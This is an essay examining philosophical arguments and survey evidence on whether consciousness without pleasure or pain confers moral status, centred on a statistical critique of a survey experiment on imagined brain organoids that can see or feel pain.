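Averages can also hide disagreement between participants. Suppose that 30% of them think any consciousness counts equally and would give the ratings in the first row, while the other 70% care only about valence and give a 5 to both organoids that see but feel no pain. The average for the organoid that sees only brightness is then 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.7, and the averages for all five organoids match the third row, although no participant holds the view it describes. The same averages would result if every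 participant were 30% confident that any consciousness counts equally and lowered their rating in proportion, much as Chalmers does when he spares the zombies. Individual ratings could help distinguish these cases, because a divided sample should produce two clusters for the organoid that sees only brightness. But the clusters would be only one point apart, so they would be hard to detect if ratings within each group varied by a point or more.

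## The view that consciousness is neither required nor enough

The Vulcan cases were supposed to show that a being can have moral status without feelings. Shepherd argues that anyone persuaded by these cases should feel pressure to drop the requirement of consciousness as well. He also doubts that an experience as simple as seeing brightness gives a being any moral status. Together, these claims make consciousness neither required nor enough for moral status.

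### From Vulcans to zombies

Shepherd first points out that the case for Vulcans doesn't explain why a Vulcan would matter if a creature that only sees brightness does not. He thinks the best explanation is acquaintance, which is direct contact with things. Some philosophers believe only consciousness provides it. When you have a headache, for example, you are aware of the headache itself and don't have to infer it. Contact with something valuable might be valuable too. A Vulcan could then matter because it is in contact with valuable things, whereas the other creature is in contact only with a faint brightness, which has no value.

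It is hard to say which valuable things a Vulcan could be acquainted with. Many philosophers think we are acquainted only with our own experiences, and few valuable experiences remain without feeling. Shepherd suggests a sense of selflessness in meditation, the perfect execution of an action and some strange effects of hallucinogens, but these are too rare to explain why a Vulcan would matter as much as a human. A Vulcan could be acquainted with more valuable things if acquaintance extended to the outside world. However, on a test that Duncan proposed in 2015, we are acquainted with something if we cannot doubt that it exists and can rule out every sceptical scenario in which it doesn't. Sunsets and acts of kindness fail this test because we could be dreaming them.

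But we can be in contact with valuable things through testimony, inference and imagination as well as acquaintance, and a zombie apparently could be too. Asked why it was watching the sunset, Shepherd's zombie could answer that sunsets are beautiful and that they connect it with something bigger than itself. If contact with value gives Vulcans moral status, it is unclear why a zombie that knows what is valuable, and plans its life accordingly, should have none. Shepherd is very tempted to say that such a zombie deserves the chance to pursue its plans. He can say this without claiming that its mental states are valuable in themselves or that anything is good or bad for it.

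Shelly Kagan imagines a scientist who is about to cut open a small robot when its mother, another robot, pleads for its life. Neither robot is conscious, but Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong, because the robots are agents with plans and ambitions of their own. Kriegel objects that words like "desperately" and "angry" lead readers to imagine experiences the robots don't have, and he thinks only someone seriously confused would believe that rearranging metal plates harms them. Survey participants may likewise credit a being with feelings if its description mentions pleading or hope, even if the researcher stipulates that it has none.

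Vulcans also have goals, so people who think Vulcans matter may be responding to their agency. Those who value agency but want to exclude zombies could argue that agency requires consciousness. Shepherd thinks this will be difficult for anyone who can conceive of zombies, since zombies seem to plan and act as much as humans do. They could instead say that agency counts only alongside consciousness, but Shepherd finds this ad hoc. Roelofs suggests that empathy with zombies is always a mistake because zombies claim to feel things they don't feel. Shepherd replies by imagining a zombie Vulcan, which claims no feelings and asks us to consider only its goals and plans.

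An argument by Smithies would defeat this line of argument at its first step, because it implies that zombies don't know or plan anything. In a 2012 paper, he argues that thinking requires states that can play a role in reasoning, that only states open to introspection can do so, and that introspection requires consciousness. Shepherd replies that if a system has a capacity that works like human introspection, it makes sense to call it introspection even when we don't know whether the system is conscious. He also cites evidence that people draw inferences and adjust their beliefs unconsciously, which suggests that reasoning doesn't depend on introspection.

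The argument doesn't work against affective sentientists, who don't think Vulcans have moral status. People who think Vulcans do have it can also reject the argument. If they are more confident that zombies don't matter than that contact with value explains why Vulcans do, they should give up that explanation and keep both judgements. They would still need to explain what consciousness adds, and Shepherd encourages them to try. He thinks a reasonable person could hold that moral status requires feeling, requires only consciousness or requires neither, and he isn't firmly committed to any of these positions.

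### Differences that consciousness doesn't explain

Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, reaches a similar position for different reasons. He argues that we should take seriously the idea that moral status rests on functional properties, which a system has because of how it works. Access consciousness is one such property, and a machine could have it without having any subjective experience.

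Levy's main argument concerns differences between species. Siewert, Kriegel and Diane O'Leary think conscious beings have a special moral value that forbids sacrificing one of them just because others would gain more. Siewert and O'Leary base this on irreplaceability, because each of us has a stream of consciousness that is ours alone. But many other animals are almost certainly conscious, so each of them has its own stream too. Levy thinks factory farming is unacceptable, but he also thinks that if we must choose between a human life and an animal's, we should choose the human's, other things being equal. Consciousness can't explain that preference if both beings are conscious.

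Levy worries, for personal reasons, about the possible reply that humans have richer or more intense experiences. As far as he can tell, his own experiences, except for pain, are weaker than other people's. He also doesn't think a John Coltrane saxophone solo is uplifting because of how it sounds to him. If moral status depended on vivid experience, it might be less wrong to kill him than to kill someone else, or even a kitten.

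Levy also thinks that several arguments for the importance of consciousness assume what they are supposed to prove. Many philosophers believe that writing a great book would add nothing to your life if you had become a zombie. Many also believe that a perfect simulation of writing one would be worth little compared with really doing it. These beliefs make it puzzling how an achievement with no value for you and an experience with little value can be worth so much together. Gwen Bradford answers that consciousness unites the achievement with the person by bringing it into their experience. Levy asks why access consciousness couldn't unite them, since its function is to make information available throughout a system.

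The argument about species works better against the claim that consciousness explains all of moral status than against the claim that consciousness is required, because consciousness might be the condition for mattering at all while other capacities determine how much a being matters. Levy raises this possibility when he wonders whether his own faint experiences get him "in the game" and his functional properties then place him above the kitten. He concludes that consciousness may be enough for some moral value, may not be necessary and may contribute relatively little. So he leaves room for the seeing organoid to have a little moral value, whereas Shepherd doubts that it has any moral status.

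If lay people hold this view, they should object to destroying a being that plans and pursues goals even when they are sure it is not conscious. They should object only slightly, or not at all, to destroying a being that has experiences and nothing else.

### Feeling and agency as separate cues

Psychologists usually study these judgements by asking people which mental capacities an entity has and how much it matters morally. *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, describes an influential 2007 study of this kind by Gray, Gray and Wegner, which found that people perceive minds along two dimensions. One is agency, which includes self-control, memory, morality, planning and recognising emotions. The other is what the researchers called experience, the capacity to sense and feel, which includes fear, pain, desire, personality and joy. People who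 saw more experience in an entity tended to give it a stronger right to protection from harm. Agency mainly predicted whether they held it responsible for its actions, though it also predicted a right to protection less strongly than experience did.

This "experience" mixes different capacities, so it doesn't show that people care about consciousness itself. Fear, pain and joy have valence. A desire need not feel like anything, and a personality isn't an experience at all. None of the five resembles an experience without valence, such as seeing grey light without liking or disliking it. People probably attribute these capacities together, since anything they think can feel pain is likely to seem capable of fear. A score that combines them therefore can't show which one makes people want to protect the entity.

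Researchers disagree about how agency affects concern for an entity. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that people cast the parties to a moral event either as agents, who do things, or as patients, who have things done to them. If so, seeing an entity as an agent should make people less concerned about harm to it. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue that agency instead gives people a separate reason to think that an entity matters. In a series of experiments, they varied the experience of imagined beings, meaning their capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and their agency, meaning how complex their thinking and way of life are. They concluded that lay judgements of moral standing depend on both, independently.

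If agency counts independently, affective sentientism is wrong about what people think, although it could still be the correct moral view. The finding is less informative about consciousness. Neither a Vulcan nor a zombie can feel pain or pleasure, so a participant told only that a clever being lacks these capacities could be imagining either. To find out whether people require consciousness, a researcher would have to compare judgements about a Vulcan with judgements about a matching zombie.

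Sytsma and Machery also suggest that the two cues help explain why one philosophical tradition bases moral standing on feeling and another on thought. If they are right, the intuition that it is monstrous to kill a Vulcan scientist may come from the agency cue. Shepherd's challenge would then be hard to avoid, because zombies have the same projects as Vulcans. But this explanation of the intuition wouldn't show that the cue is a reliable guide to what matters morally.

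A common hypothesis in psychology is that the capacity for pleasure and pain influences these judgements most, and that this is a general feature of moral thinking. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, which reports a study in six cultures, calls the evidence for this hypothesis mixed.

### Species and resemblance to humans

Judgements about harming an entity may depend on more than its perceived mind. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, report ten studies with 4,662 participants in total. Participants found it more permissible to harm a few animals to save many animals than to harm a few humans to save many humans. This was partly because they thought animals suffer less and have lower cognitive capacity. Yet the difference persisted when the researchers described the animals as having greater capacities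 for suffering and thought than some humans, and even when participants felt more socially connected to the animals.

Caviola and colleagues attribute part of the difference to speciesism, the tendency to give animals lower moral value purely because of their species. They found that participants most resisted sacrificing humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and inanimate objects. Perceived intelligence alone is unlikely to explain why dogs ranked above chimpanzees. The difference may also arise because participants didn't fully accept the descriptions. Someone who reads that a pig can suffer more than a particular human may still assume that it suffers less, and someone told that an organoid feels no pain may suspect that it does.

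These results weaken one of Levy's premises. He says that most people share his judgement that humans typically matter more than other animals, and he wants to explain this judgement by functional properties. But if people still favour humans when the animal has the greater cognitive capacity, cognitive capacity explains only part of their preference. Levy could reply that the rest is prejudice, but then he would have to separate the prejudice from the judgement he wants to explain before he could cite popular agreement as support.

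Species could also affect how people judge organoids, since some may object to destroying the tissue just because it is human. In the two-by-two design, all four descriptions are of human tissue, so this objection lowers all four ratings. It should therefore have little effect on the comparison between seeing and not seeing, unless the ratings are already too low to fall much further.

Ladak and colleagues examined a wider range of characteristics, using artificial entities such as robots and virtual assistants. Their 1,163 participants evaluated 30,238 profiles, 26 each, and judged how wrong it would be to harm the entity. In this conjoint experiment, the profiles varied at random on 11 features, so researchers can estimate the effect of a human-like body, for example, by comparing all the profiles that have one with those that don't. Each profile also specified whether the entity expressed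 emotions, which participants in a simpler study might have assumed from its human-like body.

All 11 features affected the judgements. The most important were the capacities to express emotions and to make moral judgements, followed by recognising emotions, cooperating with humans and having a human-like body. Neither consciousness nor pain was among the features. The researchers chose characteristics that people can observe, because nobody can be certain about the inner states of an artificial entity. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), the published version of the study, adds that seven features came from earlier research and four from a pretest in which people rated the importance of 24 features.

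The high ranking of emotion expression is compatible with affective sentientism, because participants may have inferred that an entity that expresses emotions also has them. Randomising the features doesn't prevent this inference, since the profiles don't specify whether the entity feels the emotions it expresses. The effect of moral judgement is harder to reconcile with this view. Gray, Gray and Wegner classed both morality and emotion recognition as agency, yet both had larger effects than damage avoidance, a feature that suggests a capacity for pain. This is only weak evidence that participants cared little about pain, because they may have reasoned that a machine can protect itself without feeling anything.

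Ladak and colleagues conclude that people give artificial entities more moral consideration when those entities seem more human in mind, body and behaviour. Emotion and warmth matter more than the abilities people think distinguish humans from other animals, such as language and higher reasoning. If this is right, an entity could gain some consideration by resembling a human in ways that have nothing to do with experience. People might also think that a helpful robot deserves good treatment in return for its cooperation, even if they believe it feels nothing.

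### Asking people about consciousness

In their preprint *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) studied consciousness more directly, with 1,493 respondents. Of the 1,143 people in the main survey, they used about 30% for exploratory analysis and the other 793 to test predictions they had registered in advance. Another 350 people took part in a preregistered follow-up, which replicated the key findings. *Minds Matter*, the researchers' online tool for exploring the data, labels respondents as either paid participants from the recruitment platform Prolific or unpaid volunteers. Comparing the two groups is useful because people who volunteer for a survey about consciousness may be unusually interested in it.

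The researchers asked people directly how consciousness and moral status are related, gave them moral dilemmas, and asked which of various entities have each property. The direct questions ask for a principle that many people may never have formed. A dilemma shows whom someone would save, but not whether the others also matter to them. Someone who saves five Vulcans and lets a human die may still think that the human has moral status.

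Answers to a dilemma can also differ from what people would do. Caviola and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 84% of participants pressed a button they were told would redirect an electric shock from five mice to one, while only 66% said they would press it when the situation was hypothetical. Asking people about various entities involves neither principles nor choices, but the entities differ in many ways besides consciousness. The three methods have different weaknesses, so a result they all support is more credible than a result from only one.

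Hirschhorn and colleagues found that consciousness was strongly associated with moral status. This fits Mazor's finding, in *Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, that beliefs about consciousness contribute to the moral status people give imaginary aliens. But Hirschhorn's respondents saw consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient, giving moral status to entities without consciousness and denying it to conscious ones.

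Judgements about harming an entity can be strongly associated with whether people consider it conscious, even if there are exceptions in both directions. But this association doesn't show whether people are responding to consciousness or to valence. For example, suppose respondents make 100 judgements, half of them about entities they consider conscious.

| What respondents believe about the entity | Number of judgements | Judged to have moral status | Share |
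|---|---|---|---|
| Not conscious | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Conscious, but without pleasure or pain | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Conscious, with pleasure or pain | 40 | 38 | 95% |

In this example, respondents give moral status to 40 of the 50 entities they consider conscious and to 10 of the 50 others. The correlation between consciousness and moral status is 0.6, with ten exceptions each way. But among entities that respondents think cannot feel pleasure or pain, consciousness makes no difference, because 20% receive moral status whether or not they are considered conscious. The whole association arises because respondents think most of the entities they consider conscious can also feel pleasure or pain.

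One aim of the survey, according to an earlier abstract of *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, was to find out whether the contribution of consciousness can be distinguished from those of valence and cognition. The conclusion about necessity and sufficiency doesn't answer that question. People may deny moral status to a conscious entity because they think it can't suffer, as an affective sentientist would. They may also think that it can suffer but is too simple to count, or that it belongs to the wrong species. If we know only that they deny it moral status, we can't tell whether valence influenced their judgement.

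It is similarly unclear what respondents mean when they give moral status to something without consciousness. They might be thinking of agency, in which case they agree with Shepherd about zombies, or they might use "moral status" more broadly than philosophers do. Phelan and Waytz (2012) point out that pollution seems wrong mainly because it harms the environment, which isn't sentient. Someone with that reaction might say that a forest has moral status, even if they object to destroying it only because people value it. Researchers could usefully ask respondents whether destroying the forest would still be wrong if nobody had ever valued it.

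People could still care whether an organoid can see, even if they think consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status. Necessity and sufficiency are yes-or-no matters, but people can judge an act more or less permissible. Someone might believe that a forest has moral status without being conscious and that an insect is conscious without having moral status, and still object a little more to destroying an organoid that sees than one that doesn't. Hirschhorn and colleagues themselves suggest that it may be more useful to ask how much consciousness contributes. Varying pain and vision separately in an experiment addresses that question for one simple kind of experience.

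### Different people, different criteria

The respondents fell into groups with different patterns of decisions, and their backgrounds predicted which pattern they followed. Hirschhorn and colleagues infer that moral decisions depend on the person judging as well as on the entity.

The exceptions in each direction could come from different people, which matters for the headline result. Suppose that 40% of respondents give moral status to all conscious beings and nothing else, 30% give it only to beings that can suffer, and 30% give it to all conscious beings and also to ecosystems. Some respondents then deny moral status to some conscious beings, and others grant it to things that aren't conscious. But 70% treat consciousness as necessary, 70% treat it as sufficient, and nobody rejects both claims. The real groups may be very different. The example shows only that pooled responses can suggest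 that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status even when no respondent holds that view.

People may also differ in how readily they see minds in things. Ladak and colleagues cite a 2010 study of anthropomorphism, the tendency to ascribe human characteristics to things that aren't human. People with a stronger tendency were more likely to think it wrong to harm various nonhuman entities, including a computer that plays chess. They may have attributed more of a mind to the computer than others did, or they may have agreed with others about its mind but cared more about the computer. Only the second difference would be a disagreement about what matters morally. A researcher can try to remove the first difference by stipulating exactly what an entity experiences, but participants who readily see minds in things may still imagine feelings that the description leaves out.

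## The brain organoid experiment: pain and vision varied separately

In *Moral Intuition Regarding the Possibility of Conscious Human Brain Organoids*, Ota, Tanibe and colleagues (2025) used the two-by-two design on imagined organoids. Participants found it less permissible to create, use, damage or destroy an organoid that could feel pain, as almost any account of moral status would predict. They also found these acts less permissible if the organoid could see brightness, though this effect was smaller. The brightness effect is more interesting because people who care only about valence should have ignored whether the organoid could see.

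### Why ask the public?

Ota and colleagues begin by suggesting that if suffering is the only reason to worry about conscious organoids, scientists could block an organoid's pain, leave it able to see, and experiment on it as they like. Some people would still hesitate to use a conscious being this way. Whether they are right depends on whether experience matters without valence, a question on which the Positive View and the Neutral View differ.

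But consulting these theories seems circular. We want to use them to judge an organoid that sees but feels no pain. To choose between them, Lee relies on his example of a creature that sees only slight brightness, which hardly differs from the organoid. Anyone unsure about the organoid should be just as unsure about the creature, and so about any theory that rests on it.

We can avoid the circular reasoning by starting from our intuition about the case itself, as Lee does. But Lee's intuition may be unusual, so Ota and colleagues wanted a sample large enough to show how people in general react.

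The researchers chose organoids over Lee's creature because readers of an abstract thought experiment fill in the details in different ways. They varied the descriptions rather than simply asking people for their reasons, because psychologists have often found that people are bad at identifying what influences their own judgements. Earlier interview studies had found that brain organoids worry people in ways that other organoids don't, partly because brain organoids might become conscious. But it was unclear whether the interviewees distinguished consciousness from self-consciousness, or experiences with valence from experiences without it.

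Lee asks whether a world is better for containing a conscious creature, but the survey's participants judged whether acts are permissible. Someone could think that seeing a glimmer of light adds nothing good to the world and also think that it is wrong to destroy the being that sees it.

### Four organoids and four acts

In December 2021, Ota and colleagues recruited 600 people through Prolific. Everyone first read the same short introduction to brain organoids and their use in research. Each person then read one randomly chosen description of a future organoid.

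| Description | What the organoid feels | What it explicitly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | Any sensations, such as vision and pain |
| Vision only | Brightness when exposed to light | Other sensations, such as pain |
| Pain only | Pain when physically stimulated | Other sensations, such as vision |
| Both | Brightness in light and pain when stimulated | Nothing |

The descriptions differed in more than sight and pain, because only the "neither" group read that the organoid resembles the human brain in cell shape and function. If this made them more protective of it, their ratings were too low, and the study underestimates how much sight and pain matter. It could also have hidden an interaction, because lower baseline ratings reduce the measured drop from sight alone but not the drop from adding sight to pain. The phrase might instead have made the organoid seem more useful for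 research, which would reverse both errors.

A fifth group read a description that didn't mention sensations. Ota and colleagues included this group for exploratory purposes and left it out of their analysis. Ratings may differ between organoids with and without vision because sight worries people, or because reading that the organoid has no vision reassures them. Since the fifth group read neither statement, its ratings could help to show which is happening.

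Participants rated four statements, shown in random order, on the seven-point scale. The statements said that it is morally permissible to create organoids of this type, to use them for research, to expose them to physically damaging stimuli such as electric shocks, and to physically destroy them. The statements about damage and destruction included the words "without stipulating a research purpose".

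Ota and colleagues added those words because some people might find it obviously acceptable to shock or destroy an organoid for research. They also wanted to distinguish these acts from using the organoid for research, which might involve both. But the phrase is ambiguous. Some participants may have imagined a scientist with an unstated purpose, and others someone who damages organoids for no reason. The second group might object to the attitude behind the act as well as to what happens to the organoid.

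### Removing participants who imagined something else

After rating the acts, participants used the same scale to say whether the organoid they had in mind could feel pain and whether it could feel the brightness of a light. Ota and colleagues removed people whose answers contradicted the description they had read. They removed anyone who had read about an organoid without pain but answered 5 or more on pain, and anyone who had read about an organoid with pain but answered 3 or less. The same limits applied to brightness. An answer of 4, the midpoint, was acceptable in every group, so people who were undecided about what the organoid felt stayed in the analysis.

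Of the 600 recruits, 122 were in the fifth group and 6 failed an attention check. Another 115, about a quarter of the attentive people in the four main groups, gave answers that contradicted the description of the organoid they had read, even though it was only a sentence or two long. This left 357 people. *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes* (Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), a review that Ota co-wrote, mentions these contradictory answers as a sign that lay people may have trouble understanding such scenarios.

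The 357 people who remained spoke English as their first language, and most lived in the United Kingdom (37%) or the United States (31%). Their average age was 33. Sixty percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and 57% belonged to no particular religion.

Removing people after they had read the descriptions can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, even though there was a good reason to remove those who imagined the wrong organoid: we can learn little from their ratings about the right one. Suppose that a fifth of all participants imagine that every organoid sees something, whatever they read, and give every organoid a 4. Everyone else gives every organoid a 5, so the average is 4.8 in every group. The check removes the people who always imagine sight from the groups without vision, where the average rises to 5, but keeps them in the groups with vision, where it stays at 4.8. The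 averages then differ by 0.2 points, even though the description of the organoid's sight did not affect anyone's rating.

Removing sceptics could add to this error. People who don't believe that an organoid could feel anything probably have few objections to destroying one. They fail the check in the groups with vision or pain but not in the "neither" group, so removing them also makes vision and pain seem to matter more.

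Including everyone has the opposite drawback, because people who misunderstood their description will usually make the differences between groups look smaller. It is therefore worth analysing the data both ways. In an online appendix, Ota and colleagues provide analyses that include the excluded data, but the article doesn't discuss the results. If the effect of vision is similar in those analyses, selection is unlikely to explain it. If the effect disappears, selection could have produced it in the main analysis, or misunderstandings could have hidden it in the full data.

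### Pain and sight both lowered the ratings

Each participant read only one description and rated all four acts. Ota and colleagues therefore used an analysis of variance with pain and vision as between-participant factors and type of act as a within-participant factor.

| Factor | F | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | F(1, 353) = 18.53 | below 0.001 | 0.050 |
| Vision | F(1, 353) = 5.14 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
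| Type of act | F(3, 1059) = 184.79 | below 0.001 | 0.344 |

F is the variation due to a factor divided by the variation we would expect from chance, so it should be close to 1 if the factor makes no difference. The p value for vision means that if vision made no difference, chance would produce an F of 5.14 or more in about one study in forty. By the usual standard of one in twenty, the effect of vision is significant, but not by a wide margin.

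The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, which count how many independent comparisons go into each part of F. Pain and vision each have two levels, so each allows one comparison. The error has 353 degrees of freedom because there were 357 participants in four groups. We can calculate partial eta squared from F and these numbers. For vision it is 5.14/(5.14 + 353) = 0.014, and for pain it is 18.53/(18.53 + 353) = 0.050. The four acts allow three comparisons, so we first multiply F by 3, and partial eta squared is then 554.37/(554.37 + 1059) = 0.344.

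Vision accounts for 1.4% of the variation that remains once we set aside the other factors. The figure for type of act isn't directly comparable, because each person rated all four acts. This lets the analysis remove stable differences between lenient and strict people from the error, which makes partial eta squared larger. Still, the type of act clearly made a large difference to the ratings, as the group averages also show.

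| Act | Highest group average | Lowest group average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for research | 5.77 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Create | 5.51 | 4.59 | 0.92 |
| Destroy | 4.08 | 3.40 | 0.68 |
| Expose to damaging stimuli | 4.25 | 3.10 | 1.15 |

Every group's average was above the midpoint of 4 for creating organoids and for using them in research. Even people who read about an organoid that felt pain tended to find research on it permissible, though their approval was weaker. Averages fell below 4 only for damaging and destroying organoids, and only in some groups.

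Overall, participants thought it worse to expose organoids to damaging stimuli than to destroy them. Ota and colleagues compare this with our treatment of pets and laboratory animals, which many people think we may put down as long as we spare them unnecessary pain. The comparison makes most sense for organoids that can feel pain, and the averages suggest that the ranking depended on how the organoid was described. One group rated the permissibility of damaging stimuli at 4.25 on average, and no group rated destruction above 4.08, so that group must have found damage more permissible than destruction. Another group rated damage at 3.10, and no group rated destruction below 3.40, so that group must have found damage worse.

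The analysis detected no significant interactions, including between pain and type of act, so it didn't show that the organoid's capacity for pain matters more for judgements about shocks than about other acts. The three-way interaction between pain, vision and act came closest to significance (p = 0.079). It would mean that the way pain and vision combine depends on the act, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that.

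### How large was the effect of sight?

We can use the published figures to work out a rough upper limit on how many points sight took off the ratings, which partial eta squared doesn't measure. The drop from the organoid with neither experience to the one with both equals the sum of the two main effects. This drop can't be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest group averages, which is 0.95 points on average across the four acts. The effect of pain in points was about 1.9 times that of vision (the square root of 18.53/5.14). Sight therefore lowered the average rating by at most about a third of a point, and pain by at most about six tenths.

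Suppose we pick at random one person who read about an organoid with vision and one who read about an organoid without it. If the groups are about equal in size and the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the person who read about vision will be the less permissive of the two about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if vision made no difference. For pain, the figure is 63%, so neither description comes close to determining what an individual thinks.

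The estimate for vision is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about an eighth of the estimate to nearly twice its size. The true effect of vision could be anywhere from almost nothing to about as large as the estimated effect of pain.

The philosophical dispute is mainly about the comparison between the organoid that only sees and the one that neither sees nor feels pain. The main effect of vision averages this comparison with another, between the organoid that sees and feels pain and the one that only feels pain. Ota and colleagues don't report a separate test of the first comparison, which would be much less sensitive because it would use only half of the participants. If sight lowered the ratings by the same amount in both comparisons, neither would have been significant by itself in a study of this size. The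 evidence that people care about sight in an otherwise unfeeling organoid therefore depends partly on judgements about organoids that feel pain.

### Did pain matter more than sight?

Ota and colleagues conclude that people give consciousness some value regardless of its valence. They think people probably give weight to valence too. If only the presence of consciousness mattered, pain and vision should have had equal effects, but partial eta squared was higher for pain.

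They didn't test whether those two effects differ from each other, and they acknowledge that the difference may not be significant. A rough test is possible, because the main effect of pain minus that of vision equals the rating for the organoid that only sees minus the rating for the one that only feels pain. In the invented example from the first section, where each kind of experience has its own weight, these ratings were 4.7 and 4, and their difference of 0.7 is also the difference between the main effects of 1 and 0.3. If the four groups in the actual study were about equal in size, luck alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about 15% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

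The effect of vision may also be understated for reasons unrelated to valence. Participants in the groups without vision read that the organoid lacked "vision", a word most of us use for something richer than a feeling of brightness. Some may have pictured an organoid that could still tell light from dark, which would make the contrast with the other groups weaker than Ota and colleagues intended. The check on brightness limits this problem because it removed everyone in those groups who agreed that the organoid could feel brightness, but it did not remove those who were undecided.

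It may also be harder to imagine seeing only brightness than to imagine feeling pain. The check questions give this some support, because the descriptions changed people's beliefs about pain slightly more than their beliefs about brightness, though both changes were large. Ota and colleagues accept that if such problems weakened the effect of vision, they would need to reconsider their argument from the unequal effects. They suggest that future studies could show each participant several organoids, or state what each one can and cannot do.

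The absence of an interaction is a better argument for Ota and colleagues' conclusion. If only the bare presence of consciousness mattered, the interaction would be twice as large as either main effect. Given the main effects they found, a study of this size would have detected such an interaction about nine times in ten. Its absence is therefore fairly good evidence that the bare presence of consciousness isn't all that matters, unless the extra phrase in the "neither" description hid the interaction.

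It is harder to rule out that people give a little weight to bare consciousness and more to pain. That account predicts a smaller interaction, which the study would have had about a 40% chance of missing. The results therefore fit this account nearly as well as the idea that people weigh sight and pain separately.

Either way, Ota and colleagues think that no major view about the moral status of conscious organoids fully captures people's judgements. They compare this with other work in experimental philosophy, which uses experiments to study philosophical intuitions and often finds that rival theories each match something ordinary people think. They also distinguish their suggestion from a proposal by Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu, who would give further moral consideration to conscious organoids that also have abilities such as self-awareness or autonomy. Those abilities go beyond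 consciousness, whereas the survey participants seemed to draw a distinction within consciousness itself.

### What the four acts leave unclear

Ota and colleagues found no sign that vision affected ratings for creating organoids differently from ratings for harming them. The ratings for creating organoids are hard to explain if people simply think that consciousness is good. On the Positive View, even a faint experience has some value, so a supporter might welcome the creation of an organoid that sees.

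People might object to creating a seeing organoid because they expect scientists to use it and think a being with moral status shouldn't be created for that purpose. They might also find it disturbing to produce consciousness in a laboratory, whatever happens to the organoid. Only the first reason requires them to think the organoid has moral status. Asking about creating a seeing organoid that nobody will ever use or harm would help tell these reasons apart.

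All the experiences with valence in the study were unpleasant. Ota and colleagues mention this limitation and suggest testing joy and pleasure. Testing pleasure would be informative because it should affect judgements of the four acts differently. Someone who cares about valence has reason to think it worse to destroy an organoid that feels pleasure than one that feels nothing, but no obvious reason to think it worse to create an organoid that feels pleasure. If participants objected more to both creating and destroying such an organoid, they would probably be responding to something besides how good or bad its life is.

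Brightness was also the only experience without valence that was tested, and Ota and colleagues suggest trying sounds and smells. Sight may be a special case, since people associate it, but not smell, with watching and understanding. They also consider whether participants took sight as a sign of hidden pain or of self-consciousness, which would change how to interpret the effect of vision.

### How the result compares with other surveys

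The article doesn't mention preregistration, the practice of recording an analysis plan before collecting data. It refers to a power analysis, a calculation of how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size, but Ota and colleagues did this after the study. The lack of a reported plan hardly matters for the effect of pain, because its p value is so low. It matters more for the effect of vision, whose p value of 0.024 could plausibly rise above 0.05 with a different rule for removing participants or a different way of combining the four acts. There is no sign that Ota and colleagues chose their rules with the result in mind, but a preregistered replication would remove the doubt.

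Inarimori and colleagues list 13 empirical studies of attitudes to brain organoid research, and none of the others repeats the experiment. The Japanese survey by Sawai and colleagues didn't vary what the organoid feels, so it can't confirm the effect of vision. Its respondents rated their concern about several capacities and, as Sawai and colleagues note, didn't distinguish sharply between them. About a fifth weren't concerned about pain or about advanced thinking, which may mean that some people don't care what an organoid feels so long as it isn't a human individual. If the English-speaking sample also contained such people, the average effects of pain and vision would understate how much these experiences matter to everyone else.

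In a larger American study for his book *Disembodied Brains* (2024), J. H. Evans surveyed 2,095 people using descriptions of organoids with different assumed levels of consciousness. According to Inarimori and colleagues, people's support for organoid research depended on their views about nature but not on the organoids' level of consciousness. They cite this study and the one by Ota and colleagues as an example of inconsistent findings, and warn that people's answers may depend on the information researchers give them.

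The two results don't directly contradict each other. Evans varied how much consciousness the organoid had, while Ota and colleagues varied which experiences it had. Supporting a field of research is also a broader judgement than finding a particular act permissible, and people who hope for medical treatments may support the research despite qualms about some organoids. But one of the four acts Ota and colleagues asked about was using organoids for research, and they found no sign that sight mattered less for that act than for the others.

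The different ways of presenting consciousness may explain more. Sawai and colleagues point out that people who have just considered specific capacities may judge differently from those who have only heard about organoid research in general. Someone who reads that an organoid feels brightness and is then asked whether it may be destroyed has little else to base an answer on. The same person might never think of brightness when deciding whether to support the research. Such an effect would be real, but it could depend on someone drawing attention to what the organoid sees.

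## Whether the effect of vision comes from consciousness itself

Ota and colleagues conclude that people value consciousness apart from its valence. Their experiment directly shows that people became slightly less permissive when they read that an organoid could see. The conclusion follows only if participants were responding to the experience of brightness rather than something else that the mention of sight brought to mind.

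### Sight as a hint of pain

Participants may have cared only about valence and taken sight as a sign that the organoid could also feel pain. Ota and colleagues respond to this objection with the answers to their check questions. Of the 118 people who read about the organoid that only sees, 16 (14%) said it could feel pain, compared with 26 (22%) of the 116 who read about the organoid without any sensations. If sight made people suspect pain, the first percentage should have been higher than the second.

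The gap between the two figures could be due to chance, which alone would produce one this wide about 8% of the time. Even allowing for chance, sight is unlikely to have raised the share of people who clearly believed the organoid was in pain by more than about one percentage point. This is good evidence that sight did not convince many participants of the organoid's pain.

However, the comparison is flawed because only the description without sensations mentioned that the organoid resembles the human brain in cell shape and function. Some readers may have inferred from this that it feels pain, despite the rest of the sentence. If so, mentioning the resemblance inflated the 22% and could have hidden an increase due to sight.

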